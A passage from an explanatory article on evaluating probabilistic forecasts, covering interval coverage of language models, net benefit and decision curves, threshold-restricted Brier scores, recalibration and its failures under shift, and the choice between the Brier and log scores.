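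Language models also give intervals that contain the answer less often than they should. Epstein and colleagues tested small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 1,000 estimation questions from school science competitions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly raised coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of answers when it was asked for 90% intervals, and 64% when it was asked for 99% intervals.

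They used half the questions to fit the conformal adjustment and the other half to test it. After the adjustment, coverage came close to the stated levels, and the average interval score fell from 29 to 22 for 90% intervals and from 293 to 119 for 99% intervals. The adjusted intervals scored better even though they were wider, because the original ones had been too narrow for their stated levels. The original score was about ten times higher at 99% than at 90% because the penalty rate rises from 20 to 200 and the models barely widened their ranges.

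Later models did better on some questions. Qin and Andriushchenko used news articles to write 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven models could search older news before giving 90% intervals. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figures describe early 2026.

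Coverage again varied widely between groups of questions, which the overall figure doesn't show. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of the answers above 100,000. Sorting questions by their answers exaggerates the difference somewhat, for the same reason that Uninformed misses every very hot day, but the questions differ so much in scale that the sorting probably isn't the main cause. McKenzie and colleagues had suspected a similar problem in their students, who did worst on quantities from the IT industry, where the average answer was over 27 billion.

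Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much lower coverage. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The 95% intervals contained the true answer to between 9% and 44% of the questions, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before answering made no consistent difference. The models in this main test could not search, and most of the statistics don't appear in print, so the questions may have been harder.

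A conformal adjustment brought coverage near 95% for most combinations of model, setting and topic. It multiplied each interval's width by a factor fitted to 30% of the answers, at most 30 per combination. With so few answers, the rule in step 3 selects the largest error for 95% coverage. One very inaccurate estimate can therefore determine the width of every interval, and the intervals may be far wider than a larger sample would require.

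Models' intervals can be informative even when their coverage is too low. *OpenEstimate* (2025) compared six models' stated distributions with samples of real data and found that each was about as informative as five observations.

### Two numbers or one score

The argument for requiring coverage separately is the same as for calibration: users take forecasts at face value. A planner who prepares for a 90% range expects the outcome to fall outside it only one time in ten. A good interval score doesn't guarantee this, because a proper score may favour informative but miscalibrated forecasts, as Wessel and colleagues point out. The interval score also adds almost no penalty for an outcome just outside the range, but for some users the size of a miss matters little, as when a lorry is too tall for a bridge.

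But ranking forecasters by coverage and then width has the flaw seen on the calm and volatile days, and it also needs a cut-off for acceptable coverage. Suppose Informed trims its intervals slightly, to a width of 8.6 degrees, so that coverage falls to 85%. A strict cut-off would now reject Informed and choose Uninformed, whose intervals are nearly twice as wide, even though Informed has the better expected interval score (12.7 against 20.6). Informed's score would remain better until trimming had reduced its coverage to about 54%. In a small sample, the shortfall may also be due to chance, since a forecaster whose true coverage is 90% will cover 85 or fewer out of 100 independent outcomes about 7% of the time.

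A forecaster with slightly low coverage and much narrower intervals should usually rank higher. People seem to judge single ranges the same way. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, one person estimates the price of a house at $480,000 to $520,000, another estimates $200,000 to $800,000, and the house sells for $525,000. They expect many people would still prefer the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contains the price. If both are 90% intervals, the narrow estimate also has the better interval score, at 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 against 600, in thousands of dollars. It scores better until the sale price passes $548,000.

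For 90% intervals, the interval score sets the trade-off between width and misses by counting each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval as 20 units of width. Users who would weigh misses very differently should ask for a different level or work out their own losses. The score also doesn't identify what is wrong with a forecast. Uninformed and Clipped are only 1.5 points apart, yet Clipped needs wider intervals and Uninformed needs to use the information in the charts. It is therefore best to rank forecasts by the score and report coverage and mean width next to it, with coverage also given separately for each end of the interval and for any groups that users could have identified in advance.

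In Qin and Andriushchenko's results, ranking the models by coverage would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead of GPT-5.1, at 75.3% against 74.6%, but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68% of the answers and had a relatively poor score, because its intervals were wide and still missed many of the answers.

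## The case for judging by the decisions a forecast leads to

The interval score uses the same trade-off between width and misses for every user. People who judge forecasts by the decisions they lead to think users should set such trade-offs themselves. In their view, a forecast does good or harm only through what people do with it, so how much an error matters depends on how much it harms the person who acted on the forecast. Andrew Vickers of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and his co-authors have developed this view for medicine, where a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation are rarely equally bad.

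### Net benefit

Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast probability reaches their decision threshold t. A true positive is a case where they act and the event happens, and a false positive is a case where they act and it doesn't. Then

net benefit = true positives per case − false positives per case × t/(1 − t),

and higher is better. The factor t/(1 − t) follows from what a threshold means. Someone with a threshold of 10% is indifferent about acting on 100 cases that each have a 10% risk. Acting on them would produce about 10 true positives and 90 false positives, so the harm of the 90 must equal the benefit of the 10. One false positive therefore cancels a ninth of a true positive.

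For a user with this threshold, Finley's 72 false alarms cancel 8 of his 28 correct tornado calls. His forecasts are therefore worth as much as 20 correct tornado calls with no false alarms, a net benefit of 20/2,803 = 0.007. Never predicting a tornado has a net benefit of 0, and always predicting one has −0.09. Finley's forecasts therefore have a higher net benefit than never predicting a tornado, even though their hit rate was lower.

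Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show how a treatment threshold can follow from a drug's benefits and harms. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. Patients should take it if their risk is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

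### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, over the range of thresholds that users might reasonably have. It normally includes two lines for comparison, one for acting in every case and one for never acting, which is always at zero. Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006. The four rain forecasters have these net benefits at three thresholds for carrying an umbrella:

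| Forecaster | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.444 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.389 | 0.333 | −0.5 |
| Shrunken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.1, Calibrated is no more useful than Constant, because both lead the user to carry an umbrella every day. At 0.4, Overconfident is as useful as Calibrated, because exaggerating the probabilities doesn't move any of them across the threshold. At 0.9, Overconfident leads the user to carry an umbrella on all the "likely" days, although rain isn't probable enough to justify it, and the user would do better to ignore the forecasts. Overconfident has a better Brier score than Constant but is less useful at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9.

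Vickers and colleagues explain the curves with an invented study of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. One in ten has the aggressive kind that benefits from early treatment, and doctors usually biopsy all the men. A model predicts who has aggressive cancer, with an AUC of 0.79. Below a threshold of 2% or 3%, biopsying everyone has the highest net benefit. Above that, the model does best up to 20%, the highest threshold they consider reasonable. At 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any aggressive cancers.

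A decision curve can also help when other measures favor different models. *Decision curve analysis* (2023) describes a comparison of two real prostate cancer models. One had the higher AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't choose between them from AUC and calibration alone. Net benefit reflects both, because poor ranking and miscalibration can each lead to wrong decisions at the doctor's threshold. It doesn't include the burden of collecting the data a model needs unless the analyst subtracts that separately.

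### Two tests and a disputed ranking

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that the Brier score can favor the test that is worse for patients. They imagine that 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure with a fairly harmless treatment. They compare a highly specific test, which detects 50% of patients with the disease and correctly clears 95% of those without it, with a highly sensitive test, which detects 95% and correctly clears 50%.

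Among 1,000 patients, the specific test misses 100 of the 200 who are ill and wrongly flags 40 who are healthy. The sensitive test misses 10 and wrongly flags 400. If we treat each result as a forecast of 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of mistakes, which is 0.140 for the specific test and 0.410 for the sensitive one. But with a threshold of 5%, a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The specific test then has a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.040/19 = 0.098, and the sensitive test has 0.190 − 0.400/19 = 0.169.

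Assel and colleagues also took a model with an AUC of 0.75 and shifted its probabilities up or down, which left the AUC unchanged:

| Test or model | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, well calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
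| Model, risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.042 |
| Model, risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| Model, risks far too low | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.008 |

The version that underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, although underestimating risk is more dangerous here. Net benefit at a 5% threshold reverses the order. Treating everyone is a sensible policy for such a disease, but it has the worst Brier score in the table.

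Because scoring the tests as if they forecast 0 or 1 may seem unfair, Assel and colleagues also assigned each test result a probability equal to the observed frequency of the outcome among patients with that result. The Brier scores moved much closer together, to 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one, but the specific test still scored better.

The example shows that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better decisions for a given user. At a threshold of 20% the two tests are equally useful, and above 20% the specific test is more useful. The Brier score's ranking is therefore right for some users, but not for patients with this disease.

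### The Brier score as an average over users

Flores and colleagues reply that the Brier score already measures the loss from decisions, averaged over every possible threshold. As in Hand's criticism of AUC, a user with threshold c loses c from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss. These are the extra losses compared with a perfect forecast, when an unprevented event causes a loss of 1 and precautions a loss of c. Now suppose users with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 all act on the same forecast p.

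- If the event happens, users with thresholds above p have not acted, and each loses 1 − c. Their losses add up to ∫ (1 − c) dc from p to 1, which is (1 − p)²/2.
- If it doesn't happen, users with thresholds below p have acted needlessly, and each loses c. Their losses add up to ∫ c dc from 0 to p, which is p²/2.

In both cases the average loss is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss. (The main theorem in the article omits the factor of 2, but the proof in its appendix includes it.) *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) uses losses of 2c and 2(1 − c) instead, which makes the average loss equal to the Brier score.

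In the rain example, users with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 who follow Calibrated lose 0.1 a day. Those with lower or higher thresholds lose less. The average loss over all thresholds is 0.08, half of Calibrated's Brier score of 0.16, which confirms the constant.

The same calculation gives the log score if each threshold c has weight 1/(c(1 − c)). When the event happens, the factor 1 − c cancels and the total is ∫ (1/c) dc from p to 1, which is −ln p. When it doesn't happen, the total is −ln(1 − p). A 5% threshold has about five times the weight of a 50% threshold.

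This explains the result for the two tests. The sensitive test is more useful at thresholds below 20% and the specific test at thresholds above it. The Brier score averages over all thresholds, and four-fifths of them are above 20%. No doctor would demand a 90% risk before giving a harmless treatment for a deadly disease, but the score gives that threshold the same weight as 5%.

At a single threshold, net benefit equals the base rate minus loss/(1 − c). Millard and colleagues point out that the model with the higher net benefit therefore always has the lower loss.

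### Counting only plausible thresholds

Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over only those thresholds that users might plausibly have. If the range runs from t₁ to t₂, the restricted Brier score is

[(p* − x)² − (x* − x)²] ÷ (t₂ − t₁),

where p* is the forecast and x* is the outcome, each moved to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside. With a range of 5% to 20%, a forecast of 0.7 counts as 0.2, because every user in the range would act on either number. If the event happens, the score is 0, since everyone acted. If it doesn't, the score is (0.04 − 0.0025)/0.15 = 0.25, twice the average cost of a needless action.

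With this range, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific test 0.18, so their order now agrees with net benefit at 5%. Treating everyone scores 0.20, slightly worse than the specific test, although it has the higher net benefit at 5%. Above a threshold of about 12%, treating everyone is less useful than the specific test, so the choice between them still depends on the patient's threshold.

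The restriction can change which model people choose. Flores and colleagues compared models that predict breast cancer, for doctors deciding whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Experts disagree about whether the threshold for offering it should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, trained with 2% in mind, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three. On the score restricted to 1.66–3% it was the best, at 0.00055 against 0.00066. This is a single data set, but it shows that people who choose by the ordinary score can reject the model that is most useful for their decision.

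A narrower range also gives forecasters less reason to be careful. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.7 gets the same score under the 5–20% range by saying 0.99. The restricted score is therefore proper but not strictly proper. The same is true of net benefit, under which a forecast only has to fall on the right side of the threshold. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* distinguishes closeness to the true probabilities, which the Brier score measures, from usefulness for a decision. Both matter to someone who may later use the same forecasts for another decision.

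### Matching the measure to the decision

Flores and colleagues sort measures by whether users can decide each case separately or must act on a fixed number of cases, and by whether users know the threshold, or that number, when they choose a model.

| | Each case decided separately | A fixed number of cases, K |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or K uncertain | Brier score, log score | AUC, AUPRC |
| Threshold or K known | Net benefit; hit rate if both mistakes cost the same | Share of the top K that have the event; share of all events in the top K |

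They consider separate decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation in practice, but the proper scores that suit it were rare in their survey of 2,610 conference papers. At ICML, a general machine-learning conference, fewer than 5% of the papers with yes/no predictions reported such a score, while 56% reported the hit rate. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, 61% reported the hit rate. At CHIL, a health conference, 34% reported the hit rate and 79% reported AUC.

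Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to read the papers. A stronger model gave similar results, and the researchers checked a handful of papers themselves. The finding that proper scores are rare is probably reliable, because it only requires recognising names. Judging whether a paper used unsuitable measures is harder. The stronger model classified nearly all the papers as concerning separate decisions, but the researchers left this out of their summary because it required more complex reasoning. Many machine-learning papers also test a method without a particular user in mind.

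### What the medical guidance recommends

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (final version December 2025), Van Calster, Vickers and colleagues review 32 measures for models that support medical decisions. They check whether each measure is proper, and whether it either describes purely statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures meet both criteria and 14 meet one. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

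The hit rate fails the first criterion at most of the thresholds that matter in medicine. If doctors treat patients whose forecast risk is 5% or more, a forecaster can expect to improve the hit rate by reporting a 6% risk as 4%, because 94% of such patients don't have the disease. But the doctors would then fail to treat patients they would have wanted to treat.

The guidance recommends four reports for every model:

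- AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the forecast probabilities, shown separately for patients with and without the event.

The Brier score meets both criteria, but the guidance calls it neither essential nor inadvisable, on the grounds that separate checks of discrimination and calibration show more clearly what needs improving in a model. Poor discrimination suggests looking for better predictors, while poor calibration suggests that the model doesn't fit the population. The guidance also says that overall scores are more useful for comparing models on the same data, which was not its main subject. It therefore doesn't contradict the case for ranking forecasters by a proper score, but it rejects the idea that good statistical scores alone can justify using a model on patients.

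### Who sets the threshold

Vickers and colleagues argue that a model is useless without a threshold, because nobody can act on a 40% risk of cancer without knowing whether it is high enough for a biopsy. A threshold reflects how someone weighs two kinds of harm, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that it varies between clinicians and between patients. For the ovarian tumour model in the guidance, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to agree on the range with clinical experts and patient focus groups before the analysis.

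If one model has the highest net benefit at every threshold in the range, the users' disagreement about the threshold doesn't matter. If the curves cross, anyone choosing a single model for everybody has to combine the results across thresholds. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this with an average that gives the thresholds unequal weights. Its example is aggressive cancer surgery, where younger patients might have a threshold of 10% and older ones 20%, because younger patients usually gain more from successful treatment. Flores and colleagues object that this method requires experts to state how widely the thresholds are spread around a typical value, and think it is easier to ask for the two ends of the range.

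Neither approach fully solves the problem. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, show that knowing everybody's threshold is not enough. They imagine two groups of patients of equal size. In one, a drug does little good and little harm, and the threshold is 10%. In the other, the decision is a matter of life and death, and the threshold is 11%. An average that counts the groups equally would be misleading, because the decision matters much more for the second group.

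Which of the two tests from Assel and colleagues is better on average can depend on what we assume matters equally to every patient. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 5% and half have 40%. The sensitive test's net benefit is higher by 0.071 in the 5% group and lower by 0.150 in the 40% group, so the specific test is better on average. But adding up net benefits assumes that detecting a case is worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that an unnecessary treatment is equally bad for everyone, and measure net benefit in unnecessary treatments. With the same thresholds and test results, the sensitive test is then ahead by 1.35 per patient in the 5% group and behind by only 0.225 in the 40% group, so it is much better on average.

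The Brier score rests on a third assumption, that the harms of a miss and a false alarm add up to the same total for everyone. Millard and colleagues find that neither this assumption nor the one behind average net benefit holds in general. Older men, for example, may have a higher threshold for a prostate biopsy because they have fewer years of life to gain and a greater risk of complications. The Brier score's assumption fits only if the added harm of a false alarm exactly offsets the reduced harm of a miss.

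An evaluator who averages over users therefore has to specify how much each group has at stake, which cannot be determined from forecasts and outcomes alone. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that this is unnecessary if each group can have its own model. A hospital could then use the sensitive test for patients with a threshold of 5% and the specific test for those with a threshold of 40%, without deciding whose losses matter more.

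## Whether poor calibration can be repaired afterwards

People who judge by ranking and people who judge by calibration disagree partly about how easy it is to correct bad probabilities. Shrunken's forecasts are useless at face value, but anyone who knew that Shrunken had divided the probabilities by 100 could multiply them back. If such corrections are easy and reliable, ranking should take priority when choosing a forecaster, because adjusting the numbers alone cannot produce good ranking. If they are difficult or unreliable, someone has to test the calibration before anybody acts on the forecasts.

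The argument for ranking is that recalibration can't add information. It replaces each stated probability with another by a fixed rule, so it can't separate two days that received the same forecast. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, point out that if the rule always gives the higher of two forecasts the higher new probability, any improvement in a proper score comes from calibration alone. No recalibration can bring Shrunken's Brier score below 0.16.

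### Two ways to relabel forecasts

Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, assumes that the right log odds lie on a straight line when plotted against the stated ones. It works like this:

1. Collect past forecasts and their outcomes.
2. Convert each forecast p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Find the numbers a and b for which a + b × (log odds), converted back to a probability, gives the best log score on the past cases.
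4. Use the same a and b to correct every new forecast.

The number b is the calibration slope. Shrunken's forecasts of 0.008 and 0.002 have log odds of −4.82 and −6.21, while the observed frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 have log odds of 1.39 and −1.39. The line through these two points has b = 1.99 and a = 10.99. This line maps 0.008 to 0.8 and 0.002 to 0.2, so the Brier score falls from 0.493 to 0.16. AUC stays at 0.80 because the ranking of the days doesn't change.

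Simpler versions fit only a or only b. Fitting a with b fixed at 1 shifts all the log odds equally. For Shrunken this gives forecasts of 0.67 and 0.33, which are right on average but too close together, and the Brier score is 0.178. Temperature scaling fits b with a fixed at 0. It would repair Overconfident completely, with b = 0.30, but it could never raise Shrunken's forecasts above 0.5, because negative log odds stay negative when multiplied by a positive b.

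Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that the event shouldn't become less frequent as the forecast rises:

1. Sort the past cases by forecast and give each one its outcome, 0 or 1, as a provisional value. Cases with the same forecast share their average.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one up the list, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of cases.
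3. Repeat until the values never fall.
4. Give each new forecast the value of the past forecasts nearest to it.

For Shrunken, the two observed frequencies already rise from 0.2 to 0.8, so the method returns them without averaging. Suppose instead that forecasts of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 had outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.5. The corrected forecasts are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

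*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the forecasts, but is more prone to overfitting. In the small example, it produces completely certain forecasts from only one dry day and two wet ones. It also turns a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which raises AUC on those five cases from 0.83 to 0.92 without any new information.

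### The ovarian tumour model

ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an AUC of 0.91, had a calibration problem. Of the 894 women in the study, 434 had cancer, 23% more than the total of about 353 implied by the model's probabilities. The calibration slope was 0.93, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right and the main fault was that they were too low.

Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration and calculated every measure again:

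| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Hit rate at a 10% threshold | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity at 10% | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| F1 score at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

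All the strictly proper measures improved. (The article reports that the total log loss rose from 370 to 377, but the second figure should be 337, because the log likelihood it gives is −337.) The hit rate, specificity and F1 score became much worse, even though the probabilities were closer to the truth.

The counts behind the table explain this. At a threshold of 10%, 578 women qualified for advanced surgery under the original model, and 414 of them had cancer. Recalibration raised the predicted risks and put about 118 more women over the threshold, 13 with cancer and 105 without. The hit rate falls because it weights all mistakes equally, and recalibration removed 13 and added 105. But a doctor with a 10% threshold accepts nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found, so the 105 extra operations offset only about 12 of the 13 extra cancers found, and net benefit rises slightly.

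The gain is tiny because 13 in 118 is 11%, only just above the 10% threshold. At that threshold, the repair made the probabilities better calibrated but hardly improved the decisions. The study measured the repair on the same 894 women it used for the fitting, so the ratio and the slope are exactly 1. With so many women and only two fitted numbers, this probably makes the repair look only slightly better than it is, but the table doesn't show how the correction would work at another hospital or in a later year.

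### How a correction can improve the ranking

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built a corrector for language models' forecasts that also raises AUC. Their Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that takes the text of a question and another model's forecast. It outputs a distribution over the event's possible probabilities, which is a mixture of five beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast.

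They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. One part of the training rewards a good log score on the outcomes. The other rewards matching the spread of human forecasts, or of market prices over time, which tells the calibrator more about each question than a single yes or no. The test used 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the results were:

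| Forecasts | Brier score | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 | 0.034 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.038 |
| After the calibrator, trained on outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.732 | 0.036 |
| After the calibrator, trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.742 | 0.027 |

AUC could rise because the correction depends on the question as well as on the original probability. If Claude gives 30% to two questions, Platt scaling must give both the same corrected probability, while the calibrator can raise one and lower the other. In the rain example, someone who knew the wind direction could replace 0.8 with 0.96 on the "likely" days with a west wind and with 0.64 on those with an east wind. This would raise AUC from 0.80 to 0.84 and lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.147.

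The calibrator is partly a second forecaster, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about information. When Dai and colleagues withheld the initial forecast, the calibrator still reached an AUC of 0.650 from the question text alone. AUC also rose for all seven language models whose forecasts they corrected.

Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method, nevertheless accounts for 0.017 of the 0.021 drop in the Brier score. Without it, Claude's forecasts did worse than a constant forecast of 17%, which would have scored about 0.141 because 83% of the test questions resolved "No". This supports putting ranking before calibration, at least when the new questions are like the old ones.

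### Corrections under changed conditions

A correction can make forecasts worse when conditions change. Suppose Shrunken's correction is fitted on the original hundred days and then used in the drier place, with 50 wet days and 450 dry ones. The correction still turns 0.008 into 0.8, but only 31% of "likely" days are wet there. The corrected forecasts have a Brier score of 0.160, worse than the 0.099 for Shrunken's uncorrected ones. Forecasts with the right local frequencies would score 0.075.

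In this example the repair is simple, because only the base rate has changed. The odds of rain are a ninth of what they were, so lowering a by ln 9, or about 2.2, makes every forecast right again. But to rely on this repair, a user has to know that nothing else has changed.

Dai and colleagues saw a similar failure when they applied their corrections to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi. For the model Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.148 and the Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Isotonic regression also made both worse. A likely reason is that "Yes" was more common on Kalshi, so corrections fitted to lower probabilities lowered them too far. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still reduced the ECE to 0.059 and the Brier score to 0.228, perhaps because it could adjust for the type of question.

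Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how often corrections survive such a move. They used language models as judges that state how likely another model's answer is to be correct. There were eight small judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. For each judge they fitted a correction on one kind of task and tested it on another, 448 times in all:

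| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of tests in which the score got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, fitted on another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 outcomes from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The corrections helped on average because the judges' own probabilities were very poor, with a mean Brier score of 0.414. Four larger judges started from a better score of 0.299, and for them Platt scaling fitted on another task made the score worse in 55% of tests. A correction from another task can do more harm when the original probabilities are better. Each task had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy, but the advantage of using 16 outcomes from the same task appeared again when a different model wrote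 the answers.

No method can guarantee good calibration in a new setting without outcomes from it. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two settings whose cases all look identical, although the event happens 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Someone who sees no outcomes must give the same probability in both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. Estimating the new base rate from the forecasts alone made the judges' scores worse in 49% of tests.

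Similar problems occur in image recognition. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that standard corrections worked well for familiar or slightly altered images but could make calibration worse when the images changed severely. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Methods that improved calibration after the change often made it worse on the original kind of image, so users may have to choose which conditions to prepare for.

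### How many new outcomes a repair needs

Even in the right setting, a correction fitted to few outcomes partly fits chance variation. If someone replaces each of the two rain forecasts with the frequency of rain observed on n past days of that kind, chance adds 0.16/n to the expected Brier score. With five days of each kind, the expected score is 0.192, barely better than Overconfident's original 0.196. With 25 of each, it is 0.166. The same procedure makes Calibrated's score worse on average, because those forecasts needed no repair.

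Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found the same pattern in real data. They used a 2015 survey of American school students to build a score that estimates whether a student has reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it to four later surveys. AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the observed-to-expected ratio moved from 0.83 in 2017 to 1.02 in 2021 and 0.90 in 2023, a change that AUC alone would not have shown.

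They then compared ways to repair the calibration. With 250 new records, which typically included only 19 to 27 attempts, changing the intercept *a* worked better than refitting the whole model in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Refitting lowered AUC by about 0.04. The intercept correction met their standard for close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 records, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. In 2021 the old score was already well calibrated, and updating it mainly added noise. The intercept correction worked well partly because the calibration slope had stayed close to 1. A model whose slope had changed would need more than an intercept correction.

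A repaired model can also become miscalibrated again over time. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility treatment, where clinics in Europe began transferring fewer embryos and freezing more, which may change how well older models predict success. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed three models of complications after surgery through ten years of records from US veterans' hospitals. An automatic monitor checked for worsening calibration and selected a correction when it found any. The model for deaths needed two corrections, the pneumonia model four and the readmissions model six.

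The corrections kept overall calibration stable, which is good evidence that repair can work for years when outcomes are known within 30 days. But for pneumonia they improved calibration more for men, who made up 91% of the patients, than for women, and in later years the calibration gap between the sexes was wider than it would have been without them.

### What would settle it for a particular use

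Users don't need calibrated probabilities if they act only on the ranking, as when a hospital ranks patients to fill a fixed number of beds. When users act on the probabilities themselves, whether they can repair poor calibration depends on how many local outcomes they can collect before conditions change again.

People choosing a forecaster can use past cases from the place where they will use the forecasts to test whether poor calibration can be repaired. They can fit a simple correction on the earlier cases, then score the corrected and uncorrected forecasts on the later ones. They should fit the correction on as many cases as they will have in practice, and check important groups of patients separately. A poorly calibrated forecaster that ranks cases better is the better choice if its corrected forecasts score better than those of a well-calibrated rival in this test.

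Overconfident would pass against the fifth forecaster, whose calibrated forecasts score 0.197, because ten past days of each kind are enough to bring Overconfident's expected score down to 0.176. The NICE Framingham model of cardiovascular risk is a much weaker candidate for repair. Its AUC was only 0.005 higher than that of the well-calibrated QRISK2, and it predicts ten-year risk, so doctors would have to wait a decade to check a correction on today's patients.

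## Whether the choice between the Brier and the log score matters

Anyone who compares forecasters on past cases has to choose a proper score. Most of the comparisons so far used the Brier score, and the main alternative is the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score. Honest forecasts have the best expected score under both, but the two scores can rank a pair of flawed forecasters differently.

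### Where proper scores agree

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over cases. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it stays dry. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69 either way. Scores range from 0, when the forecaster was certain of the right outcome, to infinity, when the forecaster was certain of the wrong one. Gneiting and Raftery trace the score back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, two years after Brier's paper.

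Suppose the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p. The expected log score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its slope as p changes is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected score therefore falls until the report reaches q and rises afterwards, so only the honest report minimizes it, and the log score is strictly proper.

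For the Brier score, the slope is 2(p − q). For other smooth, strictly proper scores for yes/no events, it is p − q times a positive factor that varies from score to score. All these scores therefore rank q as the best report, and if two reports are both too high or both too low, they rank the one closer to q as better. But if one report is too high and the other too low, the ranking depends on how steeply the expected score rises on each side of q, which differs between scores. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many cases.

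### Overconfident against Constant

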